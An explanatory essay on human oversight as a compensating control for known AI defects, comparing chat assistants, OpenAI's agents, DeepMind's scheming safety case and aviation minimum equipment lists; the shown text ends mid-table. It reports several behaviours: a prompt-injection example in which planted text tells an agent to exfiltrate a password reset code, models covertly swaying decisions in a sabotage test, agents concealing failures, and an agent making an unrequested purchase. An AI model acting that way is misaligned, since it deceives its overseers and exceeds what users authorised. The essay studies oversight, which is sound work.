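# Human oversight as a compensating control for known AI deficiencies

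## The argument that an overseer makes a flawed AI system safe enough to use

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Doctors oversee diagnostic software, for example, and caseworkers oversee programs that sort benefit claims. Often the overseer is there as a general precaution, in case something goes wrong. But some organisations release a system they know makes a certain kind of error, and justify the release by pointing to the person who will check its work.

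People in other fields reason similarly. Under written conditions, airlines fly with some equipment out of order, and auditors sometimes accept one control in place of another that has failed. But Gaube and colleagues observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard for AI without specifying what it should involve.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft letters to patients. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) The assistant drafts 20,000 letters a month, and 1 in 200 contains a wrong drug dose: ten times the intended amount, say, or the dose from before the patient's last appointment. The hospital learned the rate by checking a sample before launch, but it cannot tell in advance which letters are wrong. A doctor signs every letter before it goes out. The hospital's case for using the assistant runs like this:

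- Premise: the assistant has a known defect, which is that it sometimes writes a wrong dose.
- Premise: the signing doctor will catch the wrong doses before they reach patients.
- Interim conclusion: the risk that remains is acceptable.
- Conclusion: the hospital may use the assistant.

The argument has gaps even if its factual claims are true. "Will catch" must mean "will catch enough errors" rather than "will catch every error", and how many is enough depends on how bad a missed error is and how much harm the hospital has decided to accept. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in its 2023 guidance on device software that makers write down their criteria for acceptable risk before the initial risk evaluation. The order matters because a hospital that waits to see how many errors get through can set its standard at that number. The step from "acceptable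 risk" to "may use" also assumes that nobody could reasonably have fixed the assistant instead, and that wrong doses are its only problem.

### Known defects, and what can be done about them

A known defect is a failure that the developer or deployer knows an AI system produces, even if nobody knows when it will next occur. Medical device regulation has a similar concept, the "unresolved software anomaly", which is a defect the maker has left in the software after judging, based on risk, that it could remain. For each anomaly, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the defect, how it was discovered and, if known, its cause, evaluate its effect on safety (including how operators will actually use the device), and give the reason for not fixing it. Releasing a product with a known defect is therefore not irregular in itself.

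The FDA cautions that the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead a maker to choose the wrong safeguards. In some cases, therefore, the maker should assume that the failure will happen. Safety then depends entirely on whatever can keep the failure from harming the patient. The hospital is in a better position because it has a measured rate.

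It has no such rate for the defects it does not know about. Suppose the assistant also sometimes leaves out an allergy when a patient's record runs to a second page, and nobody has noticed. The doctor might spot the omission, but nobody has told the doctor to look for it, and a good record of catching wrong doses is poor evidence about missing allergies. The problem is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so testing before release cannot identify every sequence of actions or every way of failing. An agent's overseer usually has to deal with both known and unknown defects at once, so an argument based only on the known ones covers only part of the risk.

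The doctor's signature is a compensating control, a safeguard that people rely on because another safeguard, or the system itself, is deficient. The US standards agency NIST defines *compensating controls* more strictly in its glossary for information security, where the substitute must give "equivalent or comparable protection" to the standard control it replaces. To apply that definition, the hospital ought to state whether it is comparing the signed letters with the output of an assistant that had no dosing fault or with the letters doctors used to write unaided. The unaided letters set the easier standard, since they presumably contained some wrong doses too.

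A compensating control leaves the defect in place. The developer could instead repair the assistant itself, for example by making it copy each dose from the prescribing record rather than compose it. Wrong doses would then become rarer regardless of how attentive the doctor was.

A redundant backup, by contrast, is a second component that does the same job independently, so that one can fail without the other. A pharmacist who worked out each dose from the patient's record, without seeing the draft, would come close to this. A doctor who reads a finished draft is a weaker safeguard, because the draft has already suggested an answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, sets conditions under which human review can contribute independence, including that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

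A warning label ("AI-generated: check all doses") only passes on information. It assigns nobody to do the checking, and it stops no letters.

Safety engineers rank such measures in order of preference. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Design comes first because protection built into a product tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people get round them, and users do not always follow instructions. The guide also forbids makers to offer information as a substitute for safe design or guards. It counts supervision as a way of reducing risk, so it does not rule out the signing doctor. But a hospital that took the ranking seriously would have to explain why repairing the system was not reasonably possible.

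Residual risk is the harm still expected after all safeguards have been applied. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a few missed tenfold overdoses may matter more than many trivial errors. IEC's vocabulary entry on *residual risk* (2013) distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. The company that sells the assistant supplies a product that gives a wrong dose in 1 letter out of 200. The doctor's check comes later and is one of the user's measures, because the hospital runs it. If the company tells its customers that the product is safe because a doctor will check the letters, it is relying on a safeguard that it does not run and probably cannot observe.

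### Where the overseer stands

An overseer is the person assigned to watch, check or approve what an AI system does and to stop or correct it. An overseer can have formal authority to intervene but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had formal authority to override the result. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

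Overseers with real authority can exercise it at different moments. Some approve each action before it takes effect, which is commonly called having a human in the loop. The signing doctor does this, since no letter leaves without a signature. Approval beforehand gives the overseer the best chance of preventing harm, but it is labour-intensive because someone has to look at every item. It can also become a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include people to tick a box but leave no real room for their judgement.

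Other overseers watch while the system acts and intervene when something looks wrong (a human on the loop). Hospitals already run infusion pumps this way, with fixed limits on dose and flow rate and staff who monitor the pumps. A doctor would be in the same position if the letters went out automatically ten minutes after drafting unless the doctor stopped them. Manheim and Homewood point out that this kind of supervision fails when harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. For some systems, such as the low-level control of a car's fuel injection, such supervision was never possible.

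An overseer may also review the work afterwards. A pharmacist could check the doses in a sample of last month's letters. This may be enough where people can undo the harm. A bank that discovers a fraud late, for example, can sometimes still reverse the payment. The pharmacist's review would come too late for a patient who had already swallowed a wrong dose, but the hospital would learn from it how many wrong doses its doctors were missing, and could then change the assistant or the checking.

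Manheim and Homewood want separate words for these jobs. They use "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, which aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control, as when an alarm summons a person who can shut the system down. By these definitions, the signing doctor exercises control and the sampling pharmacist exercises oversight, but people usually call both of them overseers. An organisation can therefore easily promise prevention when it provides only a monthly audit.

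They concede that the distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, a factory has an automated production line and a human quality inspector. Managers can describe the inspector as standing outside the line and correcting its output, or they can treat the two as one system. The same choice affects what the hospital measures. If the system is the assistant alone, its error rate is 1 in 200 and the doctor is a separate safeguard. If the system includes the doctor, its error rate is the share of signed letters that contain a wrong dose, which nobody yet knows.

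### The premise that usually goes untested

The hospital has tested its assistant but not its doctors, which is typical. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them proposed or enacted legislation, and found that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Their drafters rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and when they cited research on how people use algorithms, it was usually to express reservations. Green also argues that the assumption does harm by reassuring the public about tools that ought to worry them. In Green's view, officials who would trust an algorithm only if people often overrode it should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough.

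A much more careful document had the same gap. Google DeepMind had published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting) to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for the evidence behind that step and found a short paragraph, which they judged to be closer to an "intuitive analogy". The safety case had treated oversight as too familiar to need proof, as such arguments usually do. The reviewers offered counter-examples, including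 the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The safety case concerned an ability the model lacked, not a known defect, and the reviewers could not establish whether Google had used it to decide on a release.

Medicine offers only indirect evidence of how often doctors catch an AI device's errors. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* links only 34 of them to registered prospective trials. This suggests that few people have studied what happens once a device is in use. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, published studies still commonly compare the AI with the physician, when the useful comparison is between physicians with and without the AI. The wider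 research on overseeing AI has a similar gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of it is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

One reason for the neglect is that a signature looks like evidence of oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening the reality, so that a record of review reveals little about whether the reviewer could have stopped anything. A record can sometimes show that review is not happening. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, but applying this rule requires enough cases. A doctor who has signed forty letters without changing a dose may have seen no wrong doses, but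 after two thousand letters that explanation is no longer believable.

To test the claim about the doctor, the hospital could break it into parts. For organisations that have nothing better, Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that involves multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Coverage is the share of faulty outputs that reach an overseer. The hospital sends every letter to a doctor, but many organisations pass on only the cases that software has flagged, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on this routing as well as on the reviewers' competence. Detection is the share of those faults that the overseer notices. Remediation is the share of noticed faults that someone then corrects, which for the letters has to happen before the patient reads them. The product is the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that the overseer stops or corrects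 before they do harm. Because the parts are multiplied, a low figure for any one of them makes the catch rate low.

The EDPS would object to the whole approach. It rejects as flawed the assumption that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings, and it holds that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses". Taken literally, this principle rules out the hospital's argument regardless of any measurements. The EDPS's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many had neither the time nor the tools to challenge the recommendations with confidence.

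Most of the reasons behind the principle, however, are factual claims that will not hold everywhere. The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often make subtle errors and that overseers lack time, tools and authority. But a wrong dose is visible in the text, and a doctor who knows the patient and has a few minutes may well notice it. Green, a critic of oversight policies, cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. The EDPS's worry about incentives is harder to answer. An organisation that relies on its overseers may put off testing and improving the system, and a diligent doctor increases that temptation, because people feel less pressure to repair the assistant when fewer wrong doses reach patients.

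*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as either a quantity to measure or an explicit assumption of the deployment. A hospital that has not yet tested how well its doctors catch wrong doses could at least state in its approval document the share it assumes they will catch, so that a sceptical pharmacist could see the figure and dispute it.

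## Where AI companies rely on an overseer for known defects

The hospital employed the doctors it relied on, so it could train them and could have given them fewer letters to check. An AI company that sells a product with a known defect usually relies on the customer to oversee it, but the company cannot choose its customers and rarely sees them at work.

### Chat assistants and the advice to check

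The best-known defect of chat assistants is hallucination, in which they present inaccurate or invented material as fact. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi note that companies tell users their commercial assistants can make mistakes and recommend checking the answers and any important information.

How much protection this gives depends on the question. A user can check in a minute when a treaty came into force, but someone who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable probably doesn't know enough to judge the answer, and might have to pay a lawyer to check it properly. Long texts and computer code are even harder to check, because there is often no single correct version to compare them with.

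The hospital's doctors could at least know to look for a wrong dose and roughly how often to expect one. A general notice does not give users this information. It appears with correct and incorrect answers alike, so it does not show users which answers need checking. It also leaves no record of whether they checked, so the company cannot calculate what share of errors users catch.

### Agents that ask before they act

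An agent can send an email or spend money, so an error may do harm before anyone reads its output. Developers have therefore built in points where the agent stops and asks the user.

In early 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, the company called it a research preview that "may make mistakes" and said it had trained Operator to always ask for input at critical points. OpenAI's *Operator system card*, a document on the product's risks, names two main defects: prompt injection, in which instructions planted on a website divert the agent from what the user wanted, and ordinary mistakes that are hard to reverse. The company's safeguards included refusal of high-risk tasks, monitoring, and confirmation prompts before critical actions.

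Sherwood News reported that in an OpenAI test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake in 13%, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly have been between 8% and 21%. OpenAI reported that the rate fell by about 90% after it added safeguards, which would leave a consequential mistake in roughly 1 task in 77. The 90% is harder to interpret because part of it may come from confirmation prompts. If so, it holds only for users who read each prompt and refuse the bad ones, and a customer ordering lunch may be less careful than a tester looking for errors.

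A confirmation prompt also has to appear before the user can refuse an action. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked Operator to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly bought $31.43 worth of groceries without asking. OpenAI acknowledged the failure. Even a vigilant user could not have refused the purchase, because no prompt appeared. When an agent decides when to consult its overseer, a single misjudgement can lead it both to take the wrong action and to fail to ask first. Safety engineers call this a common cause, meaning one condition that makes both the system and its safeguard fail.

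OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since retired. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained this agent to ask for explicit permission before tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. The page says that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and advises customers to monitor the agent, limit which apps it can reach and stop it at once if something seems suspicious. It gives no estimate of how often customers manage to do so.

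An example on the page shows how difficult oversight could be. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking the user's calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent comes across a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another website. Users who had turned to something else would miss this, and those who were watching would have only seconds to realise that finding a restaurant did not require opening that email. Review afterwards would not have helped a business customer much either, because OpenAI's compliance logs recorded the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

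### Dots, and the move from approving to setting rules

OpenAI's current personal agents, Dots, work continuously, each on its own computer and across whatever apps the user connects. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything" and says users are always in control. The older help page advised customers against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

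OpenAI promises to "keep important decisions in your hands" in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can write Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. In *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, Dent (2026) describes the same agents as able to work "without any supervision or assistance". The two descriptions are compatible if the user sets rules in advance, approves selected actions and leaves the rest unwatched. But writing rules takes a different skill from checking work. A doctor checking a prescription has to recognise a wrong dose, whereas the owner of a Dot has to foresee what might go wrong and write a rule against it.

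Users still check purchases before they go through. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that users review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. This review can catch a wrong item or a surprising price, because both appear on the screen. It is less useful when a Dot has overlooked a cheaper seller. The fingerprint scan also confirms only who approved the purchase, so a user could approve it without reading the list.

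OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time. Such limits cap the loss from a mistaken purchase but don't detect the mistake. With a $200 spending limit, for example, a mistaken order for $150 still goes through.

Outside advice to users largely agrees with OpenAI about which actions should need the user's approval. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, published in December 2026, recommends giving a Dot instructions before it starts work, and distinguishes between letting it find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign the user up with a new provider. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". It is sensible to let the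 agent do the research and leave commitments to the user, since research is easier to redo. But users who approve the refund request are also relying on the Dot's reading of the policy, probably without having checked it.

OpenAI uses an evaluation called LifeVal to track how well its agents perform everyday tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Measuring how often users catch the agents' mistakes would require a separate test that presents users with wrong bookings and counts how many they stop.

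### Approving commands

OpenAI describes human approval in more detail for Codex, its coding agent, which can run commands on a developer's computer. In a May account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that the agent works inside a sandbox, which controls which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Codex must ask for approval before acting outside the sandbox. The developer can approve one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session, including commands the developer has not yet seen.

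A feature called Auto-review sends many of these requests to a second AI agent instead. The agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Separate rules allow common harmless commands and either block certain dangerous ones or send them for approval. Administrators can also impose requirements that developers cannot override.

The sandbox is the strongest part of this arrangement because it works even when nobody is paying attention. Auto-review interrupts developers less often, which may leave them more alert to the requests that still reach them. OpenAI doesn't report how often developers refuse harmful commands. It has much of the data needed to measure this, since Codex can log each approval decision and the result of each action, but someone would still have to review a sample of the approved commands and decide which ones the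 developer should have refused.

### Supervised cars and assistive medical software

Tesla's driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over if the system makes a mistake. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes such systems as Level 2, meaning the driver remains responsible for noticing and responding to hazards.

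Tesla publishes the number of miles driven per collision with its driver assistance in use. That figure measures the car and the driver together, so a low collision rate could mean that the car rarely makes a dangerous mistake, or that it makes many and drivers correct them. If drivers have been correcting many mistakes, a new software version that errs in unfamiliar ways, or errs rarely enough that drivers pay less attention, could be more dangerous than the old one.

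Makers of medical AI often include a human overseer in the product's stated purpose. For instance, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is typically labeled as an aid to the radiologist, who makes the diagnosis. Its known defects are the abnormalities it misses and the healthy tissue it marks, and makers commonly report how often each occurs in testing. Those rates describe the software alone, but some makers also compare radiologists' accuracy with and without it, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. But an overall improvement can hide cases in which radiologists dropped a correct suspicion because the software had marked nothing.

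Labeling software as assistive can also reduce what its maker has to prove. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### Who carries the duty

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that it now falls "almost entirely on users". Companies and policymakers urge users to audit, review and double-check, but the researchers say the tools for doing so are virtually absent.

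To oversee an agent, a user must grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences, all while pursuing their own goal. The information they need is spread across the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the messages between its components. Much of it appears faster than anyone can read, and some of it changes or disappears. A user who wonders why the agent altered its plan may have no way of finding out. Asking the agent is unreliable because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did or conceal failures.

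*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so "almost entirely" is a judgement and not a measurement. OpenAI's practice partly contradicts that judgement, because the company runs the sandbox, the refusals and the separate check on Dots, and business administrators set some of the rules for Codex. But most of these safeguards are automatic. When a bad action gets past them on a personal account, the customer is usually the only person who can stop it, so the paper's claim holds better for human oversight than for safety measures in general.

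The companies have a reasonable case for giving users this role, because users know things that no developer can. OpenAI could not have learned from any test which of two Annas a customer meant to email, or what day their medication was due, but the customer would notice either mistake immediately. Several of Operator's reported errors were of this kind.

Early release also exposes defects that testing misses, and it is better to learn about an agent's failures from a small group first than from everyone at once. When OpenAI launched Operator, it said early feedback would play "a vital role" in making Operator more accurate, reliable and safe. The company first offered Dots only to subscribers on its $100-a-month Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use the product. OpenAI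 says working with those subscribers made Dots more reliable before it extended access to the $20 plan in December.

However, users can report only the errors they notice. The company also tends to miss the errors that users miss, so it gets the least feedback on the failures that oversight does not catch. The early users may also be better than ordinary subscribers at spotting mistakes, since OpenAI described its Pro subscribers to reporters as "the power user audience" and as eager early adopters. Safety was not the only reason for the timetable. Altman also attributed the limited launch to Dots' heavy demand for computing power, and OpenAI credits efficiency gains for the wider release.

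### DeepMind's appeal to ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed for the sake of argument that the model had a defect, scheming. The company argued that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

Whether a model needs exceptional stealth to evade oversight depends on how good its overseers are. If ordinary oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a less stealthy model could evade it, and a poor score on a stealth test would no longer be reassuring.

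*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* develops this weakness into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The counter-case begins with gaps in DeepMind's description of default oversight, which does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve or refuse an action, how quickly they can intervene, where they take a concern or how they would shut the model down. The setting is also vague, since "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or much of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without a clearer definition of the overseers' job, nobody can estimate their catch rate.

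The reviewers question the comparison with supervising employees, which rests on three assumptions. The first is that ordinary supervision has been enough to prevent severe harm by staff. They dispute this with the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company's normal controls let the update through without anyone having to hide anything.

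DeepMind also had to assume that organisations would supervise AI systems at least as closely as they supervise employees. But organisations use AI partly to save labour, which gives them a reason to loosen its permissions. People also tend to scrutinise a system less as they come to trust it.

The remaining assumption is that AI systems resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight, but AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more than their overseers can read. Many copies may also run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a flaw in those weights affects every copy, unlike a fault in a single employee. The reviewers add that if AI systems help to write the software used to monitor and log AI, that safeguard is no longer independent of the systems it is meant to check.

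The reviewers report that in one of DeepMind's own tests, an exercise on sabotaging decisions, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. People did not necessarily catch the other attempts, since some may have failed because the model was unpersuasive. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with assuming that human oversight works.

The reviewers do not try to show in their counter-case that Gemini would cause severe harm, and they praise DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do. They judged the safety case by the standards of a release decision, although it may have been only a research exercise. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had also partly answered the criticism in the original safety case by listing several of these weaknesses, including that people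 might trust AI more than they trust colleagues and supervise it less. DeepMind considered these weaknesses important but expected its conclusion to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

They ask developers who rely on human review to show how it operates, with sample logs, near misses and evidence that the controls were used in the relevant setting. OpenAI's account of Codex shows that a company can publish some of this information. It explains what triggers a request for approval and which rules developers using Codex cannot override, but not how long they spend on each request or how many harmful commands they let through.

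## How airlines are allowed to fly with broken equipment

An airliner can legally take off with some equipment out of order under an approved minimum equipment list (MEL), which lists the items that may be broken in flight and the conditions and time limits for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the system in an advisory circular, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

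The FAA developed the idea because not every flight needs every item. An aircraft that will not fly at night, for example, may not need a working landing light. Many conditions in these lists keep the aircraft out of situations where it would need the broken item. Others require the crew to do the item's job, much as the hospital asked its doctors to catch the wrong doses.

Normally an aircraft is airworthy only if it matches its approved design and is safe to operate, so a broken item can ground it. An approved minimum equipment list (MEL) counts as a change to that design, which allows the aircraft to remain legally airworthy with certain items broken. If the airline doesn't meet one of the MEL's conditions, the aircraft is no longer airworthy, even if the flight would have been uneventful.

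### From the master list to the airline's list

The process starts with a master list for each type of aircraft. The manufacturer proposes the list, usually while the FAA is certifying the aircraft. A board of technical specialists, engineers and FAA inspectors develops it, and the FAA then approves it. In May 2026, an FAA manager signed a revised *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the older models of the Boeing 737. Boeing hosts copies of such lists, but its page *Dispatch Requirements* notes that the contents belong to the FAA.

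FAA staff commented on a draft of the 737 list in February. One reviewer asked for standard wording where an entry had moved to another document, and pointed out a dash missing from a repair column (FAA, 2026). These corrections are small, but they show that someone outside Boeing reads individual entries.

Each airline then writes its own list to suit its aircraft and flights. It can leave items out or add conditions, but its list may not be less restrictive than the master list. If it leaves out an item that affects airworthiness, that item must work at take-off. Wings, engines and landing gear never appear on the list, because every flight needs them.

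The airline sends the FAA its draft list, along with its repair procedures and the relevant parts of its training for pilots and ground staff. Inspectors first check that the package is complete, and normally finish a full review within 90 days of that check. The airline must correct any deficiencies before the inspectors approve the list.

Most entries come with provisos, which are conditions the airline must meet before flying with the item out of order. The master list can state them loosely because it serves many airlines operating under different rules, but an airline's own list has to be specific. The FAA may not approve an airline's proviso that reads "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", or one that calls for "alternate procedures" without setting them out. Such wording leaves the crew to work out what to do, perhaps minutes before departure.

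The FAA gives the example of distance-measuring equipment, which tells pilots how far they are from a radio beacon on the ground. In a master list, the condition for flying with it broken may read only "As required by 14 CFR", meaning the federal aviation regulations. That is accurate but does not tell a pilot whether a particular flight is legal. For an airline's list, the FAA would accept "May be inoperative provided flight remains below FL 240" (roughly 24,000 feet). A dispatcher can plan a flight to meet this condition, and the pilots can confirm it from the altimeter.

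The altitude matters because US rules require the equipment on some flights at or above it, and an MEL cannot waive an operating rule. In 2024 the FAA clarified in a notice to its inspectors, *Policy Letter 34 Minimum Equipment List Revision 5 Requirements*, that equipment must work if specific operating rules require it, unless the agency has approved otherwise.

By this standard, a notice telling users to check an AI system's answers is too vague.

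Many entries also carry the letters (M) or (O). An (M) means someone, normally a mechanic, must perform a specific maintenance procedure before the flight. An (O) means someone, normally the crew, must follow a specific procedure when planning or flying it. The airline must write these procedures and remains responsible for them, whoever does the work.

### Deferring a fault

Suppose the crew of a 737 finds at the gate that the valve supplying hot air to one wing is stuck closed, so they cannot keep that wing free of ice. Under the February draft of the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026), the valve may stay closed "provided airplane is not operated in known or forecast icing conditions".

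The entry carries both letters, so the airline cannot just note the fault and fly. A mechanic carries out the maintenance procedure and puts up a placard marking the item as out of order. A dispatcher looks for a route without icing and records the fault on the flight's release. If there is no such route, the flight has to wait for a repair or another aircraft. The airline, the dispatcher and the captain are all responsible for making sure the aircraft is airworthy.

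An airline can defer a fault at any time until the pilot applies power for take-off. If the valve had failed during taxiing, the pilots would have had to contact the dispatcher and the maintenance staff before continuing. They would have arranged a repair or a deferral, and the dispatcher would have checked the route again. Once the aircraft has taken off, the list no longer applies. The crew handles the failure with the flight manual and checklists, and the airline must deal with it before the next take-off.

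Each item has a repair category, which sets how long the airline may leave it broken:

- **A:** the interval given in the item's own entry
- **B:** 3 days
- **C:** 10 days
- **D:** 120 days

For categories B, C and D, the repair period is counted in consecutive calendar days, starting the day after the fault is discovered. The wing valve is in category C, so the airline must repair it by the end of 5 February.

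An airline may extend a category B or C interval once without the FAA's approval. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can refuse this privilege to an airline that abuses it. Further extensions need the FAA's approval, as does any extension for an item in category A or D. An extension may not exceed the original interval, so the airline could give itself until 15 February at most to repair the valve.

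The FAA also expects the airline to track every deferral. A supervisor reviews how many deferred items each aircraft has, why any repair is late and when it is likely to be done. If the airline is waiting for a part, someone has to check that the order is valid and has a firm delivery date. Without these checks, an airline could easily leave a repair deferred indefinitely.

The number of deferrals per aircraft matters because two faults that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together. In the 737 draft, an airline may defer a fault in one of the two air conditioning packs, which supply air to pressurise the cabin. It may instead defer a fault in the passenger oxygen system and fly at up to about 25,000 feet, but only if both packs work.

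Nobody can write such a rule for every case. A list of 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs, and many more combinations of three or four. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, accepts that a master list will probably not cover many of the possible combinations. The system then depends on the judgement of airline staff, whom the FAA tells to consider how several faults might affect each other and what would happen if something else failed during the flight.

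The system also depends on people reading the minimum equipment list (MEL) correctly. In Business Aviation Insider's *Understanding Deferred Maintenance*, Mike Wuebbling, a maintenance manager for Boeing's executive flights, says his team has often seen it misinterpreted. He also warns against misusing the separate list of nonessential furnishings, because some people want to add anything the MEL leaves out.

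### What a request for relief must contain

With few exceptions, an airline can list an item only if it appears in the master list. Paragraph 4.6 of the FAA circular sets out the questions the agency needs answered when someone asks permission to fly without equipment added after certification. The same questions would suit almost any known defect.

Some of the required information is routine. The request should describe the system and its purpose, the proposed relief, the effect of flying without the item, and the (M) and (O) procedures. It should also identify any operating rule that requires the item and any conflict with the flight manual. The remaining questions test whether the aircraft would still be safe:

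- **Transfer of function:** what, or who, will do the item's job while it is out of order?
- **Next most critical failure:** which further failure would now matter most?
- **Crew workload:** how much work does the fault add, and how will the airline reduce the resulting risk?
- **Emergencies:** does an emergency procedure depend on the item, and what could the aircraft no longer do in an emergency?

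When the wing valve is stuck, nothing else keeps the wing free of ice, so the route is supposed to avoid icing conditions. But if an engine failed far from an airport, the aircraft might have to descend into icing cloud that the crew had planned to fly over, and stay there for a long time. This is probably why the 737 draft excludes flights that could be more than 120 minutes from a suitable airport.

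If the DME is broken, other navigation equipment would take over its function, and losing that equipment might be the next critical failure. The crew might have to confirm their position by other means, which adds work. Staying below FL 240 also burns more fuel, so the dispatcher has to allow for that.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks similar questions in *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014). They cover lost capability or safety margin, crew workload, the worst failure that could happen next, and the next external event that the item was designed to protect against. For the wing valve, that event is icing, so the manufacturer has to consider what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

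The FAA may reject a request that does not adequately justify the relief. The hospital's argument for its letter-writing assistant would probably need more work. The hospital addresses transfer of function, since the doctor takes over getting the dose right. But the next critical failure is the doctor missing a wrong dose, and the hospital has not said whether anyone, such as a pharmacist, would then catch it. It has not estimated the workload either. If checking the dose adds one minute to each of 20,000 letters a month, the doctors need another 333 hours a month.

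### Avoiding the hazard or relying on the crew

The entries for the wing valve and DME both keep the aircraft out of conditions in which it would need the missing item. In other entries, people do more of the work. These examples come from the FAA draft for the 737:

| Item out of order | Main condition | Time limit | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing anti-ice valve, stuck closed | Stay out of known or forecast icing | 10 days | Avoiding the hazard |
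| One of two air conditioning packs | Stay at or below about 25,000 feet | 10 days | Avoiding the hazard |
| Overhead unit with passengers' oxygen masks | Keep the seats below it empty | 3 days | Avoiding the hazard |
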